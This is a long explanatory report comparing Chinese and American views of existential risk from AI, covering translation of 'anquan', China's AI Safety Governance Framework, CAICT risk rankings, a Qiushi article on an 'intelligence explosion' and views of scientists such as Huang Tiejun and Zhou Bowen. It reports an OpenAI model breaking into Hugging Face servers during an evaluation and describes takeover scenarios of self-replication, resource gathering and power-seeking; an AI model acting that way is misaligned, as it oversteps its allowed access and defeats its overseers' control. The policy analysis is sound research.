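# Do Chinese AI developers see existential risk differently? The evidence, and the availability-cascade account of how such beliefs spread

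## The question, the words and the speakers

The United States and China are the two leading producers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 the people who run the industry in the two countries seemed to draw opposite conclusions about its dangers. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading laboratories to slow the improvement of their models. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Chinese companies released 16 new models that month, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited in NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had petitioned the US government to help "pace" the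 industry, and Euronews had asked in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) whether the Chinese government would listen.

The releases do not establish that Chinese and American developers hold different beliefs. American laboratories also launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants in September, as NDTV noted in *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. The two counts follow different rules, but companies in both countries clearly kept releasing models, and they differed more in what their leaders said. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a Chinese developer (here, a company or laboratory that trains large AI models, or a person who does this work at one) may say nothing about human extinction because it seems impossible or too far off to matter, or because talking about it brings no benefit.

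### What would count as a different view

A safety narrative is a shared account of what could go wrong with AI, why, how soon, and who should act. Two accounts can agree on one of these points and disagree on another, so a comparison between countries needs to cover each point separately.

1. Which dangers do people name? Candidates include extinction, terrorist weapons, unemployment and, in China, politically forbidden content.
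2. How likely do they think each danger is, and how soon do they expect it?
3. What do they think would cause it: a flaw in the system, a criminal using it, a race between companies or states?
4. Who do they think should act?
5. Do they regard slowing down as a remedy?

Even one person can seem to agree or disagree with the worried Americans, depending on the question. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He has long expected human-level AI around 2045. In a 2025 interview he said that the right response to the risks was to build stronger defences rather than to slow down, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an article in the newsletter Logogram. Someone who asked Huang only about dangers would put him close to the worried Americans and miss his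 2025 view on slowing down.

A national difference exists only if Chinese developers answer at least one of the five questions differently from Americans in comparable jobs, and if that gap is larger than the differences within each country. The second condition is hard to meet because Chinese scientists disagree among themselves. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a Shanghai conference in July 2024 where Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese laboratory, called artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) a distant possibility. At the same event, two other prominent scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, argued for an urgent shift of research effort towards safety.

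Three terms recur in these disputes. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

In a 2021 Chinese paper, Gao and his co-authors made the well-known argument that an AGI would improve itself, the improved version would do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would carry it far beyond human ability. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". But loss of control and existential risk can occur separately. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation, which was a failure of control with no bearing on humanity's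 survival. And a perfectly obedient system could help someone build a weapon that kills on a vast scale.

Chinese speakers do not always use "loss of control" in the strong sense either. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard neural networks are to steer. A researcher who only counted mentions of the phrase would misclassify his remark as a warning about machines taking over.

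### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety", as in preventing accidents, or "security", as in guarding against attack or threats to the state. Chinese Communist Party leaders used the word in a July 2024 decision at the Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy. Sheehan directly translates the clause as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", but "safety" could also be translated as "security", which would change the kind of oversight the leaders were calling for.

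The Chinese characters can be translated as either "safety" or "security", so someone who reads only the "safety" version may conclude that the Party has come to share Western scientists' fears about systems that fail or escape control. With only the "security" version, a reader will think of hackers, foreign powers or dissent, and may take the same clause as proof that China worries about something else.

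Sheehan chose "safety" based on the surrounding text. The clause is in a passage on public security, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while the Party's concerns about AI-generated content appear in a separate section. This placement suggests that the clause is about large-scale threats to the public, but it doesn't show whether the drafters had loss of control in mind.

TC260 gave its 2023 draft standard for generative AI services an English title containing the word "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published an English translation of the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, reasoning that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

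*Anquan* can also mean a third thing, protecting the political order from undesirable text, for which English has no everyday word. The draft requires companies to filter "illegal and unhealthy information" out of training data and to keep a library of keywords and a bank of test questions that a model should refuse. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, pointed out that in a related standard of March 2025, the regulators put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 risks.

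China's own English-language media vary too. In October 2025, China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) presented an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law as a way to regulate AI "security risks". Five days later, *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, said the same amendment concerned the technology's "safe and sound development". Some careful translators write "safety/security" where the context leaves the sense open. Sheehan does this, as does Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

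The terms "controllable" and "AGI" also need careful reading. Senior Party figures have long wanted AI to be "controllable", and Sheehan judged from the context that they mostly meant China's sovereign control over the technology, not the ability to switch off a runaway system. The Chinese term for AGI can equally mean "general artificial intelligence", without the connotations of the English abbreviation, according to Concordia AI's newsletter issue *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

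### Who is speaking

The Chinese record comes from several kinds of organisation, and English readers mostly meet it through a handful of interpreters.

- DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax are younger private-sector companies whose main business is AI models. DeepSeek became famous with its R1 model of January 2025.
- Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are large technology firms with interests far beyond AI. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Huawei also makes AI chips.
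- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which Huang chairs, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou directs, are state-backed research laboratories. The Shanghai laboratory is among the most active in China in safety research.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI. Companies must file a model with it before a public launch in China.
- TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to its 2025 risk framework, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) noted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.
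- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a government-linked think tank that tests models and publishes reports on AI policy.
- Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Ding's newsletter ChinAI translate and explain Chinese material in English. Concordia AI, for instance, organised the translation of a scholars' draft law, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

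The interpreters choose which texts outsiders see, and some of them know the people they write about. Scott Singer, who works with Sheehan at Carnegie, organizes dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Colville observed that two scientists who contributed to the March 2025 standard had written a paper on AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Such contacts are informative, but they may overrepresent safety-minded Chinese experts.

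Statements from a minister, a professor and an engineer are different kinds of evidence. At China's main annual political meetings in 2026, Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, said that AI must "remain under the control of people". President Xi Jinping had used nearly the same wording in 2023, so Li's statement is good evidence of the official line, but not of what anyone at Moonshot believes. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the company Qi-Anxin, warned at the same meetings that AI could escape human control and called for more use of AI in cyber defence, which is his company's business. Zhang Bo is a professor, but he is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems.

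The engineer in this case worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models. He rejected Amodei's proposal because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Testimony from developers is scarce, but this comes from one man and covers only the question of slowing down. He could hold that view and still fear loss of control.

Occupation also distorts the comparison between countries. Sheehan notes that company executives often dominate the American debate about AI policy, while in China academics staff the government's advisory bodies and business leaders are less eager, or less able, to shape public argument. The best-known American warnings therefore tend to come from chief executives and the best-known Chinese ones from professors, so differences between Amodei and Andrew Yao may reflect their jobs as much as their countries. The gap can shrink when the people compared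 have similar jobs. In 2023 Yao and the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the same paper, which warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". But people choose whether to sign such papers, so the signatories' agreement is weak evidence of what colleagues who did not sign believe.

### Public words and private beliefs

Political limits make public statements in China an uncertain guide to belief. According to the Logogram article, experienced people can be expected to keep quiet about views that conflict with Party guidelines, and a prominent figure will sometimes repeat a message on instruction. The economist Timur Kuran calls such behaviour preference falsification, which means saying in public something other than what one privately believes or wants, under social or political pressure.

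But where the leadership has not settled its position, the Logogram author argues, intellectuals have considerable room to comment on their own fields, and what they choose to raise is some indication of what they think. So a statement is better evidence of a speaker's views when the speaker could safely have said something else. Li could hardly have announced that AI need not stay under human control, but Huang could probably have safely chosen another topic when he wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" and wondered whether humanity would meet angels or devils.

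Some outsiders suspect that Chinese experts talk about safety to lull foreigners. The Logogram author finds this unlikely because most of the statements collected are in Chinese, on local platforms, and many come from speeches in China to exclusively Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English. Statements meant to reassure foreigners would be made where foreigners could easily find them. Sheehan and Singer make a similar argument about the 2025 risk framework. It has an official English translation, but the authorities released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and took a different initiative to the United Nations the week after.

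This argument rules out only one motive. The Logogram author grants that some experts may comment largely to place themselves in a global class of far-sighted technologists, and thinks this is more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is. A speech to a Chinese audience can serve that purpose too. The argument also relies on statements by senior scientists, so we can learn little from it about company engineers who don't give speeches.

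American company statements have a comparable weakness, for commercial reasons. When Amodei published an earlier long essay on AI's dangers, Quartz said it "also reads as a positioning statement". The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *不聽美企喊放慢？* that his September appeal for a slower pace came alongside demands for limits on exports of advanced chips and for action against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Both measures would hold back Chinese competitors. The Global Times reporters concluded that the real aim was to keep market dominance, though they write for a state newspaper with its own stake in that conclusion. A self-interested warning can still be sincere, and the text of an essay will rarely show whether it is.

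Counting speakers is of limited use in either country. In an availability cascade, a belief seems more plausible the more people repeat it in public, so a hundred speakers may provide little more evidence than the first few.

### Four rival answers

Observers have given four main answers to the question of whether Chinese developers see the danger differently.

- The views are converging: Sheehan found mounting evidence of shared concern in 2024, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."
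- The views differ at the root: Colville holds that the Chinese state puts political control first, and a commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts a Chinese story of national mission with a Western story of risk.
- The safety talk is for show: Chinese speakers profess concern while nobody intends to act on it, a suspicion that the Logogram author describes in order to reject.
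- The difference reflects a lag in capability and will fade: people who build weaker systems have had less reason to be frightened so far, and will come round as their models catch up.

Some of these views can be true together. Those who see convergence look mainly at which dangers appear in Chinese texts, and they can point to institutions such as the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers describe as the country's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Colville looks at which dangers come first and whom the rules protect. A regulator can add loss of control to a list of dangers and still keep political content at the top. Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, went further than those who say the talk is for show, telling a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation"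 in China at all. The Chinese speeches show that there is one, whatever the speakers' motives.

The lag answer is the easiest to put a date on. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot released a rival model ten weeks later, as Axios noted in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July but had slipped to ninth by mid-September as newer American models appeared, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The ranking does not refute Amodei's estimate, because a model can be close in general ability without being close in the dangerous cyber skills he meant. If a lag of that length explains why Chinese companies have not issued warnings like his, such warnings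 should start to appear by about the autumn of 2027.

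## What Party and government documents say about losing control of AI

Chinese regulators wrote about AI escaping human control in September 2024, two years before Amodei's essay. By November 2026, the Party's main theoretical journal had published an article about AI that might threaten human survival. These texts differ greatly in authority, and the most alarming statements tend to appear in non-binding documents.

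### How to read an official text

Party and government texts differ in legal force. Regulators can punish a company that ignores a law or a mandatory national standard. Frameworks and white papers lack that force, though companies read them for hints of what will become compulsory. Xi Jinping's speeches are not law either, but officials and scholars treat them as direction from the top. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily, describes Xi's latest remarks on AI as the basic guide to developing it safely.

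The outlet and the author matter as much. Qiushi ("Seeking Truth") is the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee, but its editors also use its website to republish other people's work. The site carries the article by Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences in Guangxi. It also carries Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an essay from Red Flag Manuscripts, a junior sister publication. Yang called panic about machines replacing people a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. It would be wrong to cite either man's view as "Qiushi's position".

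A long essay on AI in the Party press does not always state an official line, though some foreign readers treat every such essay as a decision. The Italian sociologist Massimo Introvigne (2026), in *“Magnifica Humanitas” and Xi Jinping’s Thought on AI*, wrote that a long essay in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, is "always a signal" of an ideological line. But Yang dismissed the panic in June 2026, and five months later Qiushi itself published the warning about human survival. The line may have reversed in that time, but more plausibly editors have some freedom on a subject that the leadership has not settled.

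The other clue is whether the wording is new. Officials reuse approved phrases for years, so readers learn almost nothing from another appearance of "safe and controllable". A new phrase is more informative because someone had to propose it and someone else had to approve it.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework, phrase by phrase

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best document for tracking changes in wording. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre publish it under the guidance of the CAC, and it is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect Chinese regulators to turn their framework into binding rules much faster. TC260 drafted a plan of supporting standards within four months of the release of version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, it invited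 organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

In version 1.0, of September 2024, the drafters said they could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power, and so compete with humans for control. That is how Reuters paraphrased the passage in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Each part of it does some work:

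- "Could not rule out" concedes a possibility without putting any number or date on it.
- Gathering resources, self-replication and power-seeking are the steps of the takeover story familiar from American and British writing. Nothing here concerns political content.
- Self-awareness is a less familiar ingredient. Most Western versions of the argument do without it, because a system can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious of anything.
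- The feared outcome is a contest for control. The drafters stopped short of saying that humanity might lose it, or die.

Version 2.0, released a year later, adds a first step to this scenario. AI might undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. If capabilities grow gradually, regulators can test each generation of models and tighten the rules as they go. A sudden leap would make this harder. For example, version 2.0 also proposes grading AI systems partly by their level of intelligence, and a leap would make a system's existing grade out of date.

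The drafters also gave loss of control more prominence by adding "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the framework's governance principles and putting human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. They wrote that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and that systems should have "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch is a reasonable safeguard against a malfunctioning system, but it is much less reassuring against one that has already replicated itself on outside computers, which is the scenario the drafters had described.

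Version 3.0, of September 2026, refers to a "self-accelerating trend". This suggests a more immediate worry than a leap would, because a trend is normally already under way, while a leap may never happen. The phrase also sounds closer to recursive self-improvement. However, a few words are weak evidence of a change of mind.

None of these phrases mentions extinction, but experts close to the regulator have said that version 2.0 addresses existential risks. According to The Straits Times, an interpretation published on the CAC's website after version 2.0 described the new principle as a guard against loss of control that threatened human survival and development. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in another explainer that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations, citing weapons of mass destruction developed with AI and AI that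 evolves uncontrollable behaviour. These explainers have less authority than the framework itself, but the CAC is unlikely to have hosted one that badly misrepresented it.

So far, binding or near-binding rules have dealt with failures much smaller than a conflict between AI and humanity. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Under these, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, so the phrase most naturally means an agent that deletes the wrong files or spends money it should not.

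In *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, a People's Daily commentary, Meng Fanzhe (2026) reported that the authorities had commissioned a mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for agents. Meng mentioned the standard in response to OpenAI's July incident, which he blamed on governance lagging behind the technology.

### How urgent officials think it is

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has made the most explicit quasi-official judgement of how urgent the risk is. On 24 November 2025 it released a report on AI safety, which Concordia AI summarised in its newsletter AI Safety in China. CAICT's researchers proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. They rated self-awareness and loss of control from AGI as very severe, unlikely in the near term and technologically immature, and gave them "medium-low priority". Although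 less harmful, data leaks by chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium, because they are likely to happen with technology already in use.

CAICT took the danger seriously enough to recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But its method lets low likelihood offset very high severity, and many English-language writers on existential risk reject that step. They usually argue that if the harm is the death of everyone, even a small probability makes the expected loss enormous. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of 80 million deaths. Someone could therefore accept every factual judgement in CAICT's ranking and still put loss of control at the top. The disagreement would be about how to set priorities under uncertainty and would have little to do with how well either side understands AI.

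The ranking also reflects what CAICT could measure. In the same release, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts at one kind of task, and CAICT rated two models as high risk. It had no comparable measurements for runaway AGI. The researchers were also writing eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident weakens the case for treating systems that escape their restrictions as a distant technical possibility, though it doesn't make AGI any nearer.

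The 2025 national emergency plan also covers AI. Emergency planners prepare for many things they consider improbable, so including AI is consistent with CAICT's advice to prepare for loss of control without expecting it soon. The planners may not have had runaway systems in mind, since a wave of deepfakes or a failed power-grid controller would also be an AI emergency.

Experts with ties to the government have gone further than CAICT. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report on risks to "even human survival". The report proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. One of the committee's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge, and some of the roughly 40 contributors came from institutions outside China, so the wording did not come only from Chinese experts.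 Concordia AI also noted that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that Chinese law should allow the State Council, China's cabinet, to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. He cited warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and said strict conditions would be needed to prevent abuse of the power. His proposal partly resembles the American calls for a pause, but the central government would make the decision, which would apply to named technologies. He acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

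### Xi Jinping and Chen Yixin in 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must "always remain under human control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks. No Chinese text on AI has a higher-ranking author, but the speech is among the least specific. Xi did not say how or when control might be lost.

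In his People's Daily article, Zhang Hongshi counts invented facts, misuse of data and deepfakes among the intrinsic and application risks of AI. He lists loss of control alongside malicious use, as a cause of "derivative" harm to public safety and ethics. A reader familiar with English-language AI safety might instead take "intrinsic risks" to mean hidden goals inside a model. Zhang is no authority on what Xi meant, but his classification is a reason not to assume that Chinese categories match English ones.

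Within a week, other commentators interpreted the same speech differently. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary published on Qiushi's website on 19 July, expanded on Xi's comparison of AI to a legendary swift horse that should run both fast and steadily. It named the risks as biased algorithms, people trapped in narrow information bubbles and abuse of data, and did not mention the possibility of a system escaping human control.

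By 24 July, OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) explained the idea of AI takeover to readers of the same website. Zhong retold Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips because it has no other goal. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control, included the views of the sceptic Yann LeCun, and concluded that more and more people see the risk as real. He also made a political argument, calling the incident proof that American policy pays too little attention to safety. A Chinese editor can publish a frightening story about an American company at very little risk, so the change of tone may reflect whose system failed as much as how seriously anyone takes the danger.

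The essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, dates from 13 September, the day after Amodei's. In a newspaper column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke pointed out that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. In her reading, his greatest concern is damage to social stability through deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", followed by cyberthreats that make it easier to harvest sensitive information.

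*Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti, relays a Newsweek account that labels the first of Chen's six risks "political security" instead of "social stability". The term means the security of the regime, which hostile forces could undermine by using models outside Chinese control to spread false messages. The other five risks are attacks on critical infrastructure, data theft by foreign intelligence services, export restrictions, challenges to public control and military uses. The two labels overlap heavily in Party language, but an English reader would take "social stability" as concern for the public and "political security" as concern for the Party.

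Chen's silence on extinction is weaker evidence than it looks. He runs the country's main civilian intelligence agency, and he was writing in the magazine China Cybersecurity, where he cited Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of dangerous foreign models. An American spy chief writing about Chinese models might easily leave out extinction too. The essay does show that a senior official could publish a full list of AI dangers in September 2026, at the height of the American debate, without feeling obliged to include runaway systems.

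### The Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion"

A Qiushi article published on 16 November 2026 describes an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

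Sheehan's judgement is about Qiushi, the Central Committee's journal, and not about the Party leadership. Qiushi prints speeches by Xi but also essays by officials and academics, and a warning from a professor would commit the Party to far less than the same warning from a Politburo member. In November, the journal carried a warning about human survival as an author's own view. The interpretation on the CAC's website and the World Internet Conference report had both raised human survival about a year earlier, in less authoritative outlets. Zhong had also mentioned a threat to human existence in July, but as Elon Musk's opinion.

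The translation is disputed because *baofa* (爆发) has a broader meaning than "explosion". Chinese speakers use it for volcanic eruptions, wars and epidemics, and also for any sudden boom. Yang's essay in Red Flag Manuscripts, for example, refers to the *baofa* of deep learning, plainly meaning that the field had taken off. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers prefer "intelligence burst". The usual technical translation of "intelligence explosion" uses a different verb, *baozha* (爆炸), which describes a bomb exploding.

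If "explosion" is the right translation, the author was probably invoking the argument Gao Wen and his colleagues made in 2021, in which a system repeatedly improves itself. If "burst" is right, the rapid progress could come from any source, including human researchers with more chips, and its likely speed would differ too. Critics of the translation can fairly say that the author may not have endorsed recursive self-improvement, but with either word the sentence ends with AI having goals people did not intend and human survival at stake.

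The reference to goals may matter more than the disputed noun. Version 1.0 of the framework and CAICT's report both linked loss of control to machines becoming self-aware. That makes the danger easy to put off, because a reader who agrees with Yang that AI has no independent consciousness, and is therefore a tool, has little left to fear. Zhong's paperclip machine has a goal and the means to pursue it, but no malice or inner life. The Qiushi article is closer to Zhong's view. If Chinese officials come to see badly chosen goals as the danger, they will have less reason to wait for a conscious machine before acting.

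Tang Shiqi, dean of international relations at Peking University, gave a third explanation in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), a collection in a Party journal in Jiangsu province. He asked whether people can avoid surrendering their place as masters of the world to something smarter. He answered that AI mirrors the humans it learns from, and he expects people's relations with AI to be dangerous while they go on deceiving, robbing and fighting each other. His explanation gives engineers little to act on, but it is another account of loss of control that does not depend on machines becoming conscious.

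The main objection to giving the Qiushi article much weight is that it expresses the journal's view and announces no change of policy. One way to test this is to see whether other writers repeated its phrase. They repeated Xi's July sentence almost at once. Zhong used it nearly word for word a week later, Meng did so in August, and Zhang quoted it on 1 December. But Zhang, writing two weeks after the Qiushi article, did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. He treated loss of control as one risk among several, for which he prescribed monitoring, audit trails and human backup.

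In late November the state press also mocked a New York Times opinion piece for predicting that China would soon have a "freak-out" over AI. Global Times replied in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* that Chinese debate had stayed clear-eyed, and repeated the demand for AI to be "secure and controllable". The two state press articles favour the objectors for now, but they are a small sample, and a new official line can take months to spread.

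Another possible explanation is that Chinese editors wanted to show, before Xi and Donald Trump discussed the danger of AI, that Beijing took it seriously. The article came out three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, and Trump said after the meeting that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. That would make the article partly a diplomatic gesture, but it was written in Chinese for the Party's own cadres, who are not an obvious audience for a message meant to reassure Americans.

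The Qiushi author did not ask for a slowdown, and officials and their advisers almost never do in what they publish. Zhong wrote that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. The Qiushi website's commentator called stability without speed stagnation. The Russian site sia.ru, relaying the South China Morning Post at second hand, reported that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first. His one exception was that he would restrict systems that can go beyond their design or change their own goals, which are close to the systems the Qiushi author feared. So a Chinese adviser can accept the danger, and even a ban on the worst systems, and still see no reason to slow the field down.

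### Convergence or Party control

Sheehan and Singer, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, see this record as a sign that Chinese and Western concerns are converging. They point to the new material in version 2.0 on loss of control, on open models that criminals can retrain, and on terrorists who might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They also think Chinese officials give development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice. They argue that the technical detail may be giving substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk.

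Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that convergence of this kind is partly imagined, because companies must build their models to suit the Party's political priorities. The March 2025 standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. Sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standard, so Colville suspects that "safety and security" meant much the same in the pledge as in the standard.

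He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek only gave assurances that the government protects minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes and also praised official efforts. These answers are good evidence of what Chinese companies do to get a model approved, but they cannot show whether the same companies also test for self-replication or deception.

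Carnegie's reading of the loss-of-control passages is more convincing than Colville's. The passages describe a machine that copies itself and competes with humanity for power, which cannot mean dissent under any reading of *anquan*. Colville wrote before version 2.0 appeared, so he had less of this material to account for. His argument is much stronger on legal force, because the content rules apply to every model that a company files for public release, while the takeover scenario is in a voluntary framework. Sheehan and Singer concede most of this. They describe control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date and do not expect that to change.

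The two positions can also be combined. As Sheehan and Singer observe, a system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel 2026) presents China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control, and a leadership with that priority has good reason to fear a system that nobody controls. The priority on Party control would then shape the remedies more than the fear itself. Zhou's proposal gives the off switch to the State Council, and Chen worries about models under foreign control whether or not they obey their owners. An American engineer could share the fear of a runaway system and still think that a perfectly obedient one controlled by Chen's ministry would be a separate catastrophe.

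The mandatory standard for agents should be a better test of Chinese priorities than another article in Qiushi. If the standard requires developers to check for self-replication or evasion of shutdown before release, companies will have to spend money on the scenario that the framework described in 2024. If it covers only leaks, malware and forbidden content, it will support Colville's account.

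## What Chinese scientists have said about existential risk

Chinese scientists wrote about machines escaping human control well before regulators did. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that interest in AI safety grew first in the country's elite technical community and only later among top policymakers. Huang Tiejun, for instance, published an article on superhuman machines nine years before the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The scientists also explain their reasons more fully than officials do, and those reasons lead them to quite different remedies.

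### Huang Tiejun

In his 2015 article, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building a machine that surpasses the human brain, because engineers could copy the brain's functions in hardware or simulation. Such machines would have faster components than a brain, run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He expected people to know by 2025 whether such machines were possible. According to Logogram, he was mostly hopeful. He thought a "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than people and help them outgrow their physical limits.

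By 2021, he and Gao Wen had written, with five co-authors, the paper that called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion. The paper traces the danger to three sources: people cannot interpret how models work, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a machine's "consciousness" might be uncontrollable. It recommends research into how models work, methods of alignment and control, and standards for design, training and data.

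The Logogram author finds the paper muddled. In one passage it calls for AGI to have a human-like consciousness so that the system can learn better, and elsewhere it treats consciousness as what lets a machine evade control. The Logogram author thinks that when Zhang Bo warns of machines with "subjective consciousness", he probably means machines that have long-term goals, are aware of their own situation and can plan. Official texts also tie loss of control to self-awareness. If regulators took their vocabulary from scientists, their "self-awareness" may be closer to the usual Western argument than a literal translation suggests.

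Huang signed the 2023 pause letter, and two years later he claimed the letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. The Logogram author calls this implausible, since OpenAI had launched several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview, Huang said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp.

These positions are compatible if a pause is meant to give safety researchers time to develop defenses. But someone has to do that research, and Huang's academy, BAAI, has not produced much of it. He has called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen.

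### Zhou Bowen

Zhou, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, holds that a model's safety should increase at the same rate as its capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of safety against capability would then rise at 45 degrees. The line flattens if capability increases faster, and Zhou has often said that safety work lags behind. Developers could restore the angle by slowing capability development, but he has focused on improving safety.

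The rule is hard to apply because the two axes have no common unit. If a model's score on a maths test rises from 60% to 70%, nobody can say how much safer it has to become to stay on the line. The rule works better as an argument about budgets, where money and staff can be counted for both capability and safety.

The paper that introduced the rule also arranges safety methods on a ladder. On the lowest rung, developers train a model to behave approximately as intended. Higher up, they can intervene in the system, and at the top, the model reflects on its own actions and on what people value. The Logogram author points out that some items on the ladder are goals researchers have yet to reach, such as reliable supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors.

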